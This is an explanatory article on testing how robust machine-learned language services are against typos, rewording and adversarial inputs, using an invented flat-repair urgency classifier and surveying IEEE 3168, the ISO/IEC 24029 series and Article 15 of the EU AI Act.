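# Testing the robustness of natural language processing services that use machine learning

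## What a robustness test of a language service consists of

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. An NLP service is software that takes in or returns human language and relies on a machine-learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Text classifiers, translators and question answerers are all NLP services. Many companies use NLP services they did not build, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and get an answer back.

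A robustness test measures how well a language service keeps giving right answers when its input changes. Users misspell words, drop letters, paste in web links and phrase the same request in different ways, and a few alter their text on purpose to get a wrong answer. Good results on clean text are a poor guide to how a service handles such changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a November 2019 check of three commercial services, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, that label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Swapping one character with its neighbour in tweets about airlines ("thanks" became "thakns") changed the label for 5.6%, 10.2% and 10.4% of the tweets, respectively. Newer models still have this problem. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lost about ten percentage points of accuracy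 in deciding what care patients needed when their cases were described in a more emotional tone.

The running example is an invented service that labels every customer message "urgent" or "not urgent" for a company that lets and maintains flats. Urgent messages go straight to the engineer on call, and the rest wait for the next working day.

### The service and the model inside it

A language service uses more than a model to turn a customer's message into a label. Suppose a spelling corrector first corrects the message and a filter removes spam. Other code then inserts the text into a prompt, which also contains written instructions for a language model. The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a final step labels the message "urgent" if the number is above 0.5.

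Each of these steps can change the label without any change to the model. Suppose a typo lowers the model's score for a message from 0.95 to 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the label stays the same. If the developer had set the threshold at 0.8 to wake the engineer less often, the same typo would change the label. The service would then fail a test that it passes with the lower threshold, even though the model's scores are the same.

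Spelling correction is the most obvious case, since it can repair the misspellings that a tester introduces. *New Dialogflow features* (2018) announced automatic correction for Dialogflow, Google's toolkit for building chatbots. Dialogflow can also match a customer's words to the nearest term on a list. In an example from Google Cloud's documentation page *Fuzzy matching*, "cold coffee" counts as "cold brew coffee". The same page warns developers not to switch this on for identity numbers, where a near match is wrong. The extra layer can therefore also do harm. If a corrector's vocabulary lacks the brand name of a boiler, it may change the name to an ordinary word, and the service then does worse than the model would alone.

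Some services also filter their output. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes a bank that wants a classifier to read each of its chatbot's replies before the customer does and hold back any that amount to financial advice. The reply the customer receives then depends on both the chatbot and the classifier, and either can fail.

*Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing the whole pipeline from raw text to prediction. It excludes bare language models because, without a task, it is unclear what good performance would mean. Official guidance has also moved toward testing whole systems. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, a high leaderboard rank does not show that a system is fit for use, since the model may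 still fail once a developer adds guardrails, document retrieval and conversations of several turns. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published voluntary guidelines for testing such applications, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

When the label flips in a test of the whole service, the tester knows that something in the chain failed but not what. The developer can find out by running the same inputs through the model alone, or with the spelling corrector off, but a customer who only has access to the API can't do this.

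### One message through the test

The test starts from a source input, an ordinary message before anyone has touched it:

"Water is coming through the kitchen ceiling."

Suppose a service correctly labels a message about water coming through a ceiling as "urgent". The tester then applies a perturbation, which is any defined change to an input. In this case, the tester swaps two neighbouring letters, so that "ceiling" becomes "cieling". Before sending the new version, the tester writes down the expected behaviour, which is that the label should stay "urgent" because water is still coming through. The service returns "not urgent", so the verdict is a fail. A full test repeats this over many messages and perturbations and combines the verdicts into a score.

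A tester can also expect the label to change. For example, the tester might add "and the water has reached the fuse box" to "The bathroom tap drips a little" and expect the label to change to "urgent". Ribeiro and colleagues call this a directional test, and they call a test that expects the label to stay the same an invariance test. In one of their directional tests, they added "You are lame." to tweets aimed at an airline and checked that the sentiment did not become more positive.

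Both versions compare two answers with each other, so the tester can run them on thousands of messages that nobody has labelled by hand. But because they don't check either answer against a known correct one, a service that returned "not urgent" to every message would pass every invariance test. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore add plain test cases with known answers. Our tester needs some of those as well, because a service could get a perfect robustness result and still be consistently wrong.

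The origin of a perturbation matters as much as its effect. A corruption arises by accident or at random, without regard to the model's answer. IEEE, the engineering association that published standard 3168-2024 on this subject, gives the accidental deletion, addition or repetition of characters or words as examples. A person or program finds an adversarial input by trying one change after another and keeping the one that makes the model answer wrongly.

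The two can give very different pictures of the same service. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, studied how often a change to a single word is enough to flip a text classifier. In some applications, Chandler reports, a tenth of one percent of the system's 30,000-word vocabulary accounted for almost half of the flips. That is about thirty words. A tester who substitutes words at random will hardly ever draw one of them, and the classifier will look solid. A search goes looking for precisely those thirty. (One reservation: the researchers relied on another language model to judge that the altered sentence still meant the same, so some of the flips may have been correct answers to a sentence whose meaning had shifted.)

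Tan and colleagues distinguish average-case tests, which estimate how well a service will do in normal operation, from worst-case tests, which estimate how badly it can do. The tester needs to know how common each kind of change is in real messages for an average-case test, but only that the change is possible for a worst-case test.

How far the changes should go depends on the domain of use, the range of inputs and conditions that the service is meant to handle. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023) describe a domain by its attributes, such as a maximum sentence length. For the flat-letting company, the domain might be messages in English of up to 1,000 characters, typed by customers on a phone or a computer. This would include messages with typos but not messages in Polish. A later ISO/IEC draft on statistical testing (2025) gives the example of speech recognition built for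 the German of Germany, whose domain includes background noise and borrowed English words but not Austrian German. Testing on Austrian speakers can still be worthwhile, because users then know what to expect, but a poor result does not mean that the developer has broken a promise.

Drawing that line can wrongly exclude the way some people write. Tan and colleagues object to calling whatever the training data lacked "noise", since it is often just how some community writes. They prefer the word "reliability" because it requires the developer to name the people and settings that the service has to work for. If a fifth of the company's customers write English as a second language, their grammar is part of the domain, even if the training data contained none of it.

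A tester with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its gradients (which show how its output would respond to small changes in those numbers or in the input). API customers rarely have more than this. Searching for adversarial inputs is slower without gradients, because the tester has to guess which changes to try. But the same test can run on any supplier's product, and people outside the development team can write it. Tan and colleagues want regulators to keep their tests hidden from developers, so that nobody can tune a system to pass them.

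### Why text is not like an image

Much of the thinking about robustness came from image recognition, where there is a tidy definition. Write $x$ for an image as a list of pixel values, $f(x)$ for the label the model gives it, and $\epsilon$ for a small number. The model is robust at $x$ if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\|x - x'\|$ is the distance between the two images. In words, no image within a short distance of the original gets a different label. This works because pixels come in fine gradations. Nudge every one of them slightly and the picture looks the same to a person, so nobody needs to ask whether the right label is still "car".

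Letters and words have no fine gradations. There is nothing one percent of the way from "ceiling" to "floor", and the smallest possible edit already replaces one character with another. As Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, point out, attacks on text can hardly be imperceptible as attacks on images are, so researchers ask instead that the meaning stay the same. (Look-alike letters from another alphabet can fool the eye, but the software still receives a different string.)

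A one-letter edit can also reverse a message's meaning. Replacing one letter turns "The smoke alarm is now working" into "The smoke alarm is not working", which changes the right label from "not urgent" to "urgent". A service that kept its answer would satisfy the image definition, with $\epsilon$ set at a single character, but would be dangerously wrong. Conversely, "We've got a flood upstairs and it's pouring onto our cooker" shares hardly a word with the message about the ceiling but deserves the same label.

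*The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) gives several reasons why embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts words, don't restore the tidy definition, even though distances between them vary smoothly. Almost every point in the embedding space corresponds to no word, so a model can fail the test because of an "input" that nobody could type. Restricting the test to real words solves that problem, but embeddings also place words close together when they appear in similar contexts, as "good" and "bad" often do. A rule that every near neighbour must receive the same label would then penalise a model for telling them apart. Word-by-word replacement also never turns "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller", though both are clearly praise.

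They propose defining robustness by linguistic rules, such as negating a sentence, and having a judge decide the right answer afterwards. This handles the smoke alarm example correctly, but it is much more work, because a computer can calculate distance but not meaning. Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *PerturbScore*, tried to narrow the gap by training a model to estimate how large a shift in the continuous space a given change of words amounts to. Such an estimate may help testers compare the strength of two perturbations, but it cannot show whether a perturbation has changed the meaning of a sentence.

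### Robustness beside accuracy, fairness and misuse

Accuracy is the share of right answers on ordinary inputs, and robustness is how well that share holds up when the inputs change. In the triage experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues, the most accurate model was not the most robust. Five models from 2024 and 2025 decided whether a patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The answer key was the majority view of three physicians on the original text. GPT-4o had the best accuracy on the original cases, 91.7% against 90.5% for individual clinicians. Its performance drop, the score on source inputs minus the score on perturbed ones, was 10.11 points for the emotional rewrites. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, had the lowest accuracy of the five on the original cases, but its score never dropped by more than 3.62 points.

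Some of those rewrites may have changed the case itself, so a different answer would not have been an error. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. On these cases, averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. An unchanged yes-or-no decision does not prove that two texts are medically equivalent, as the researchers concede, but it makes a change of meaning a much less likely explanation for losses of that size.

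A service is fair if it treats groups of people equally well. Swapping "he" for "she" can test either fairness or robustness, but a service may have one without the other. It may be equally unreliable for everyone when inputs change, or consistent but always worse for one group.

A test of resistance to misuse checks whether someone can get the service to do something it should refuse, such as disclosing another customer's data. The answer may be accurate, but giving it causes harm.

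### The decisions a tester has to make

Anyone who sets up a robustness test has to settle the following, whether deliberately or by default:

1. Which published requirements the test should meet, and what domain of use it covers.
2. Which ordinary changes to make to the messages, and how heavy to make them. One typo per message is a different test from five.
3. Whether to search for adversarial inputs as well, and with what query budget, the number of calls to the service allowed for each input.
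4. How to check that each altered message is a valid perturbed input, one whose correct answer is still the one the test assumes. "Now" and "not" are the warning here.
5. How to turn the verdicts into a score, and whether a message counts as handled when most of its versions get the right label or only when all of them do.
6. What counts as the same answer if the service writes free text. Two labels are easy to compare and two paragraphs are not.
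7. Where to put the pass mark, and how many messages it takes to tell a pass from luck. The ISO/IEC draft requires testers to fix the threshold before the assessment, which stops them from choosing one that the service happens to clear.
8. What to record so that someone else can repeat the test after the supplier has changed the model, the prompt or the spelling corrector.
9. How much a pass allows anyone to conclude about next month's messages from real customers, who will make mistakes that were not on the tester's list.

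## What the published and draft standards require

One published standard, IEEE 3168-2024, specifically covers testing the robustness of NLP services that use machine learning. The other relevant documents are an ISO/IEC series on neural networks in general, an ISO/IEC draft on measuring the accuracy of language systems, and a European law whose own standards are still in preparation. A standard is binding only if a law or contract makes it so, but its exact wording still matters because in ISO/IEC documents "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

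### IEEE 3168-2024

IEEE authorised the project in May 2022, and its board approved the standard on 21 March 2024. According to *IEEE 3168-2024* (2024), en-standard.eu's shop page for the standard, it was released on 9 August, and the 29-page PDF costs about €54. The correction sheet that IEEE (2024) issued that September only adds the names of fifteen contributors.

The standard covers how to categorize perturbations, test cases for those categories, metrics and how to calculate them, and use cases with the test methods that suit each. The methods must match the use case because language tasks have such different outputs. The maintenance service has two possible answers, while a translator has an almost infinite number. A test that only checks whether the answer changed would work for the maintenance service but would wrongly fail a translation that used a synonym.

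IEEE distinguishes general corruptions from adversarial attacks, which can manipulate characters, words or whole sentences. A tenant who wants a dripping tap mended tonight might misspell "drip" so that the service misses it, replace "tap" with a rarer word, or add a sentence that sounds alarming but reports nothing new. A spelling corrector might fix the misspelling but would not remove the alarming sentence, so a good result against one kind of attack is weak evidence of robustness to the others.

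IEEE 3168 is meant for developers, providers and users of a service, who can run the evaluation during testing, during validation or after deployment. A customer with only API access therefore qualifies as a tester. But IEEE's free description contains no formula or pass mark, so a supplier's claim to have "tested to IEEE 3168" is of little use to a customer unless the supplier also states which categories it tested, which metrics it used and what the scores were.

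Qing An chairs the working group and also the one listed for IEEE 3129 (2023), the equivalent standard for image recognition, which is likewise divided into common corruptions and adversarial attacks. IEEE lists no active projects for the group, so neither standard seems to be under revision.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO/IEC 24029 covers neural networks that process images, sound, sensor readings or text. Most modern language services use this kind of model. The standard's scope is broader than IEEE's because it isn't limited to language, but narrower because it covers only neural networks, and a language service may also contain a spelling corrector or spam filter that isn't one.

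Part 1 is a technical report from March 2021 that describes existing methods and imposes no requirements. In the preview on iTeh's *ISO/IEC TR 24029-1* (2021), a retailer's page, a robust AI system is one that goes on performing as well as usual "under any circumstances". Nobody can test that, so the report also sets out a workflow for narrowing the circumstances down:

1. State the robustness goals and the metrics that will show whether the system has met them.
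2. Plan the tests and write a testing protocol.
3. Run the tests.
4. Analyse the outcomes with the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret the results.
6. Decide whether the system has met the goals and, if it has not, go back to whichever earlier step needs repair.

Going back may mean changing the metrics. This is sensible if the tester chose a poor metric, but it also makes it easy to turn a fail into a pass, so the protocol should record every such change.

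The report divides the available methods into three types: statistical, formal and empirical. The flat-letting company could use a statistical method to count the errors on 2,000 misspelled messages, or a formal one to prove that no single-letter edit can change the label of a given message. An empirical method might be a month-long field trial in one building, with staff reading every message. Evaluators usually combine the three types, because each covers only part of robustness.

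Part 2, a full International Standard since August 2023, covers formal methods, which end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. According to iTeh's preview of *ISO/IEC 24029-2* (2023), these methods start from a mathematical model that captures every possible behaviour of the system. A customer with black-box access cannot write such a model. There are also infinitely many valid English sentences, so the tester has to bound the problem first. Most proofs are local, meaning that they cover variations of one sample input and guarantee nothing about other messages.

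Part 3, on statistical methods, is the most useful part for an API customer, but it is still a draft. According to ISO/IEC's stage record, national standards bodies finished voting on it on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still listed it as under development in June. The details below come from the December 2025 draft. According to its cover, the text may change and may not yet be referred to as an International Standard.

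### What the Part 3 draft means by robust

In the draft, in-domain robustness is how a system handles unusual conditions within its domain of use, including rare words and adversarial inputs. Out-of-domain robustness is how it handles conditions outside that domain.

Out-of-domain conditions include familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions. Suppose the maintenance service labels 98% of plumbing messages correctly but only 80% of heating messages, and the company designed it for equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is then 89%. In a cold January, four messages out of five are about heating, and accuracy falls to

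$$0.2 \times 98\% + 0.8 \times 80\% = 83.6\%,$$

although no single message has become harder. A test that only misspells words would never find this.

In the draft, robust behaviour can mean several things. One is stability, which an invariance test checks. A tester can look for the point where stability fails by adding typos to a message one at a time. Another is sensitivity, which allows the output to change within limits. The draft's example is a directional test from CheckList, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, in which adding a positive phrase to a text should not lower a sentiment model's confidence that the text is positive by more than a set amount. The tester needs the model's numerical score for this. If the API returns only a label, the tester will see only changes large enough to flip the label.

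Part 2 gives "sensitivity" a different meaning, which is how much the output varies when the input changes. A note in iTeh's preview contradicts this definition by describing a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its output when a change is informative, which looks like a slip for "more likely". Anyone who reports a sensitivity figure should state which meaning it has.

Two other properties matter less for a message classifier. Relevance concerns which parts of the input influenced the answer, and a person has to judge whether that influence was acceptable. Reachability concerns whether an AI agent acting step by step can reach a particular state, such as a dangerous one.

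A company can also achieve robustness by organisational means, such as having the maintenance service refer garbled messages to a member of staff. The expected behaviour for such a message is then a referral rather than a label of "urgent" or "not urgent", so the tester should measure how reliably the service detects garbled messages.

### Performance-based and direct assessment

Performance-based assessment measures the system's performance under expected and unexpected conditions and takes the difference. Direct assessment applies a known perturbation and calculates the share of test cases that fail.

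The performance drop and the direct test can give different figures for the same run. Suppose the service labels 940 of 1,000 messages correctly, and 910 after the tester puts one typo in each, a performance drop of three percentage points. If 40 messages went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, then 50 labels changed, and the direct test gives a failure rate of 5%. The drop is smaller because the 10 corrections offset 10 of the new errors.

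Direct assessment can be done without correct labels, but the tester must understand the disturbance well enough to reproduce it. ISO/IEC recommend it especially for in-domain questions. They consider performance-based assessment especially useful for out-of-domain questions, where an input may have no "before" version to compare with. In both methods, the tester compares the result with a threshold set in advance.

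The draft sorts test data into three types to match:

- A common dataset is a plain collection of realistic inputs, such as 1,000 maintenance messages to which software then adds typos.
- Instance-level contrastive data comes in pairs that differ only in the feature under test, such as the same message with and without a web link.
- Set-level contrastive data consists of two separate collections, such as messages typed on phones and messages typed on computers. They may differ in size and source.

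Separate collections are the easiest to gather but the hardest to interpret. The draft requires the feature under test to be the main difference between them, which is difficult to guarantee. For example, people reporting a flooded kitchen may be more likely to type on a phone, so phone messages could be more urgent as well as worse spelled, and either difference might explain a lower score. The tester has to document and justify how they obtained the data, whether by selecting real messages, generating new ones, searching an archive for existing pairs or altering existing text.

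An API customer cannot use some of the methods in the draft. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the same input many times with different parts of the network switched off and checks how much the answers vary. Others estimate the smallest perturbation that could change an answer, or the curvature of the model's output. The draft recommends these only for comparing models, never as an absolute measure of one model's robustness.

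The passage on adversarial robustness is poorly suited to text. It proposes measuring the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, but for a message that maximum could be two letters, one word or something else. It also names techniques such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which needs the model's gradients. A customer who can only use the model through an API doesn't have those gradients and has to find adversarial examples another way.

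### Duties from inception to retirement

At inception, before anyone builds the maintenance service, the company has to document its robustness objectives and metrics. It should work from the top down, deriving the perturbations from the domain of use. For example, customers type on phones and in a hurry, so their messages will have missing letters and missing words. The company also sets its thresholds at this stage, or during design and development if it needs a baseline measurement first. It then adds any unforeseen problems it finds in real messages, such as forwarded emails that end in several old signatures.

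Verification and validation is the stage with the most testing. The tester has to measure the effect of each perturbation separately where possible, and then the effect of "meaningful combinations". The draft leaves the tester to decide which combinations are meaningful, and ten perturbations make 45 pairs and 120 triples. A reasonable choice would be perturbations that often occur together in real messages, such as typos and missing punctuation. Each part of the domain also has to meet its own threshold, so good results on plumbing can't offset bad ones on heating. The test messages should, as far as practical, be independent in meaning from the training messages, which makes reworded training examples poor tests.

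Deployment can change a model's behaviour even without retraining. If the supplier moves the model to hardware that calculates less precisely, a score of 0.502 could become 0.498, which would change the label when the threshold is 0.5. The draft recommends a statistical check for such effects but does not require one.

Once the service is running, the company has to collect representative data regularly and use it to test the service against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If the model keeps learning from new messages, the company must test each update on both old and new kinds of data, because the service might improve on this winter's messages while getting worse on last summer's. A later re-evaluation repeats the original validation and records how the model and the domain have changed. Before a service is retired, the draft recommends a final assessment, which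 can help whoever designs the replacement.

These duties suit an organisation that controls its own model. A customer who uses a supplier's model through an API can do the regular testing but may never learn that the supplier has moved the model to new hardware.

### Accuracy measures in ISO/IEC DIS 23282

Testers need a definition of what the scores measure before they can calculate a performance drop. For language tasks, the Part 3 draft refers them to ISO/IEC 23282, which is also a draft. The German standards institute issued its edition on 4 September (DIN, 2026), and the Finnish standards body is inviting comments until 4 November (SFS, *ISO/IEC DIS 23282*, 2026).

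The draft covers how to choose, apply and interpret quality measures for a language system's results. DIN's contents list includes simple measures such as accuracy, metrics that compare generated text with a reference, and protocols for human judges. It then lists measures for individual tasks, including sentiment analysis, question answering, summarisation and translation. One chapter covers systems made of several components, as most language services are.

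For sorting texts into categories, the list gives accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score. In a service that labels messages as urgent, precision is the share of labelled messages that are urgent, recall is the share of urgent messages that the service catches, and F1 combines the two. The choice of metric can affect whether a robustness problem is visible. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are urgent, and the service catches 45 of them in their original form but only 35 after the tester adds typos. If nothing else changes, accuracy falls by one percentage point, while recall falls from 90% to 70%.

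The draft's contents list has no chapter on robustness. The nearest entries cover correcting language errors and adapting a system to a new domain. A tester can therefore take the measures from the draft but has to find the perturbations elsewhere.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

*Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the official text of the EU AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. It does not define that level numerically. The non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It also states that systems should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and it treats adversarial examples separately, under cybersecurity.

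This division differs from the one in the ISO/IEC draft, which counts resistance to adversarial inputs as part of in-domain robustness. A provider that follows the draft could produce a single robustness report and then find that part of it belongs in the cybersecurity file. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

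The duties will start later than the EU first planned because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services had been due to comply by 2 August 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The requirements now apply to them from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside products that fall under EU safety legislation from 2 August 2028 (the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A service that screens job applications would probably have to meet the 2027 date. One that sorts a landlord's repair requests probably isn't high-risk, though the company should check this against the Act's list.

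European standards are meant to define "appropriate" in terms a tester can use. The one on robustness is prEN 18229-5 ("prEN" marks a European standard in preparation). As of late August, its entry in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gave 4 August 2026 as the project's start date and listed no draft.

Many references to this standard still use its old number. An older entry in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* put accuracy and robustness together in Part 2. The series now has separate parts for logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, in that order, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* confirms that Part 2 covers transparency. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, still names Part 2 as the upcoming robustness standard.

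The timetable is tight. The Part 5 project has just under 16 months between its start and December 2027, whereas IEEE took 22 months from authorisation to approval. The comparison is rough because the European committee can presumably reuse work it did under the old number, but a provider would still be unwise to wait for the standard before designing its tests.

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further along. According to iTeh's *prEN 18282*, it has been out for formal comment since 7 May 2026, and its scope includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause model errors.

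Even a finished robustness standard may leave much of the work to the tester. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness has no meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance should hold steady, against which perturbations and in what environment. These choices depend on the use case, the data and the model, but the standards planned at the time aimed to cover all sectors and lacked that detail. The paper proposes layered standards, with more specific guidance beneath the general rules. Its criticism predates the separate robustness project, which could still adopt this approach. Still, a list of perturbations that covered both translation systems and medical scanners would be too general to help test either.

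The table lists what a tester can take from each document as of early October 2026.

| Document | Status | What it fixes | What it leaves to the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 3168-2024 | Published standard | Perturbation categories, test cases, metrics, and test methods for each use case | Which use case fits the service; the public description gives no pass mark |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Technical report, 2021 | A definition of robustness, a six-step workflow and three groups of methods | The goals, metrics and test data |
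| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published standard, 2023 | How to select and apply formal methods | The bounds of the domain and the property to prove; access to the model |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Draft; vote closed in April 2026 | Types of robustness, ways to assess it, dataset types and life-cycle duties | The perturbations and their combinations, the thresholds, and how to search for adversarial text |
| ISO/IEC DIS 23282 | Draft; open for comment | Accuracy measures for each language task | Which measure matters most, and every perturbation |
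| AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | A duty to reach an appropriate level of robustness | What level is appropriate and how to demonstrate it |
| prEN 18229-5 | Project begun in August 2026 | Nothing yet | Everything, for now |
| prEN 18282 | Draft; out for comment since May 2026 | Cybersecurity measures, including some against adversarial inputs | Accidental corruptions, such as ordinary typos |

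## Choosing the ordinary input changes to test

The ISO/IEC draft leaves the choice of perturbations to the tester, and a category in IEEE 3168, such as the accidental deletion of characters, does not specify which characters to delete or how many. The flat-letting company therefore has to list what goes wrong in ordinary messages, decide how much of each change to apply and find a way to produce thousands of changes.

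### From the domain of use to a list

The company can use both of the routes that ISO/IEC describe: top-down from the domain of use, and bottom-up from failures in real data.

The domain of the maintenance service was messages in English of up to 1,000 characters, typed by customers on a phone or a computer. Taken phrase by phrase, it suggests these changes:

- "Typed on a phone" suggests slips onto neighbouring keys, missing capitals and punctuation, and autocorrect turning "boiler" into "broiler". It also exposes a gap in the definition, because many people dictate to their phones and the company never decided whether that counts as typing.
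- "Customers" suggests the grammar of people who learned English as adults, local words for things, and sentences cut short by panic.
- "In English" covers a message that a Polish tenant wrote in Polish and ran through a translation app before sending.
- "Up to 1,000 characters" suggests three-word messages as well as long ones padded with signatures.

For the bottom-up route, suppose staff corrected 120 wrong labels last winter. Someone reads all 120 messages and finds that 30 (25%) had an old email thread below the new message. To interpret that figure, the reader must also check a random sample of ordinary messages. If only 5% of those have a thread, threads are five times as common among the failures and belong on the list. If half the failures contain a typo but so do half of all messages, typos are probably not the cause. Logs omit failures that nobody noticed, such as an urgent message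 that waited until morning without a complaint, so they can't replace the top-down route.

The ISO/IEC draft recommends describing each kind of change, how it varies and how intense it gets, with a justification. For the maintenance service, the list might look like this:

| Change | Where it came from | Example | Normal and heavy dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing slips | Domain (phones) | "Watet coming through the ceilng" | 1 or 3 per message |
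| No capitals or punctuation | Domain (phones) | "no heating baby here please hurry" | Whole message |
| Missing small words | Domain (haste) | "Water coming through ceiling" | 1 word or all of them |
| Second-language grammar | Domain (customers) | "Since yesterday is coming water from roof" | Messages by real speakers |
| Regional words | Domain (customers) | "The leccy's off and the bairn's freezing" | 1 or 2 per message |
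| Quoted threads and signatures | Log | A new message above three old ones | 50 or 600 characters |
| Dictation errors | Log | "There's a leek under the sink" | Quiet room or busy street |
| Machine translation | Log | A Polish message put into English | By language |

### Typing errors

Software usually simulates typing errors by replacing, inserting or deleting a letter, or by swapping two neighbouring letters. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MulTypo, a generator that uses these four operations to imitate human typing. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, and it swaps two letters only if a typist would strike them with different hands. Its chance of picking a word rises with the square root of the word's length, and it places errors more often toward the middle or end of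 the word.

On average, readers judged 10 out of 15 English sentences with MulTypo errors to be natural, compared with 4.8 for a generator that did not account for keyboard layout. For Arabic, MulTypo did no better than that generator. Language models also performed better on text with MulTypo errors, so a test that inserts random letters may make a service look worse than it is. However, MulTypo's rule about hands is based on ten-finger typing, which fits our example badly because people reporting a leaking ceiling are typing with their thumbs.

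The usual measure of severity is the share of words with an error, but it treats short and long messages differently. If each word has a 10% chance of an error, the chance that a message of $n$ words has at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{\,n},$$

which is 57% for 8 words and over 98% for 40. MulTypo instead multiplies the rate by the number of words and rounds to the nearest whole number. At 10%, a four-word message such as "Gas smell in kitchen" then gets 0.4 errors, which rounds to none. If urgent messages tend to be short, the test would skip many of the ones that matter most. A fixed number of errors per message avoids this.

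To choose realistic numbers of typos, the company can count the misspelled words in a few hundred logged messages. The average can serve as the normal test level and the worst 5% of messages as the heavy one. Higher levels can still show where the service breaks down, but they are a poor guide to how it performs in ordinary use. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged because changing a digit can change the correct answer.

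The four operations rest on the assumption that people type words letter by letter. Someone typing Chinese often spells out the sound in Latin letters, using a system called pinyin, and can produce the wrong character. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) studies mistakes caused by Japanese input software. It also describes an earlier benchmark, READIN, which contains pinyin mistakes and speech-recognition errors in Chinese. An English typo generator would not produce these errors.

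### Missing words, repeated words and extra text

People in a hurry leave out small words, and a clumsy edit can double one ("the the"). A program can delete or repeat words at random, with the share of affected words as the severity. Even a little random deletion can change the meaning, which may depend on a single word. Without "not", "I can not turn the water off" no longer calls for an engineer. It is safer to delete only words such as "the", "is" and "at", because the message still reads like a real one even when all of them are gone.

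Removing punctuation is the simplest change to test, and it can affect a model's answers more than one might expect. In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) removed the punctuation from a set of questions and changed nothing else. The score for BERT, a 2018 language model, fell by 5.1 points on a 100-point scale measuring how well its answers matched the right ones.

Extra text can change labels more often than typos do. When Ribeiro and colleagues added random web links and user names to tweets, Microsoft's sentiment service changed its label for 9.6% of them, Google's for 13.4% and Amazon's for 24.8%. Swapping letters changed the label less often on all three services. Random user names make sense for tweets but not for repair requests, where the tester should add signatures, legal disclaimers and quoted emails taken from the log. The severity of the change depends on the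 length and position of the added text.

The added text also has to be irrelevant. A quoted email about last year's flood makes a hard and realistic test because it contains the words that ought to trigger an "urgent" label. But if the customer wrote "it's happened again" above it, the old email is relevant because it describes the new problem.

### Rewording and dialect

The easiest way to reword a message is to replace words with synonyms from a dictionary, but this can easily produce nonsense. "Disclosure" is a synonym of "leak", for example, but it makes no sense in a message about a leak under the sink. Another method is back-translation, in which software translates a sentence into another language and back. In an example from Ravichander and colleagues, "What has a Lama determined to do?" came back from German as "What has a Lama decided to do?", which is natural but barely different.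 A person or a language model can change much more by rewriting the whole sentence.

There is no good way to measure how severe a rewording is, because the number of changed words is only weakly related to how much the meaning changes. Someone therefore has to check the reworded messages, which takes more work than checking typos.

Dialect is even harder to generate, because it involves both grammar and vocabulary. The most trustworthy examples are real messages from people who speak the dialect, or standard messages those speakers have rewritten as they would put them. *Jais 3* (2026) describes how the developers of an Arabic-centred language model built training data for robustness. Native speakers wrote 1,392 seed prompts, most of them with features such as misspellings, run-together words, false premises or dialect mixed into standard Arabic. A language model then produced five variants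 of each, and the developers kept 6,000 after removing near-duplicates. They also kept a separate set for misspellings whose meaning is ambiguous. A tester could build test messages in the same way, and it makes sense to separate the ambiguous ones here too, because no one can say what the right label is for a message that could mean two things.

A sentence that contains every feature of a dialect is a caricature. A plain message with one or two regional words is closer to how people write to their landlord. Dialect and second-language grammar also occur alongside typos. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) examines second-language English and typos both separately and together. For the maintenance service, this combination is an obvious candidate for the "meaningful combinations" that the ISO/IEC draft requires.

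### Speech, scanning and translation

Some errors come from software that handles the text before the service does. A tester can imitate that software or run real input through it.

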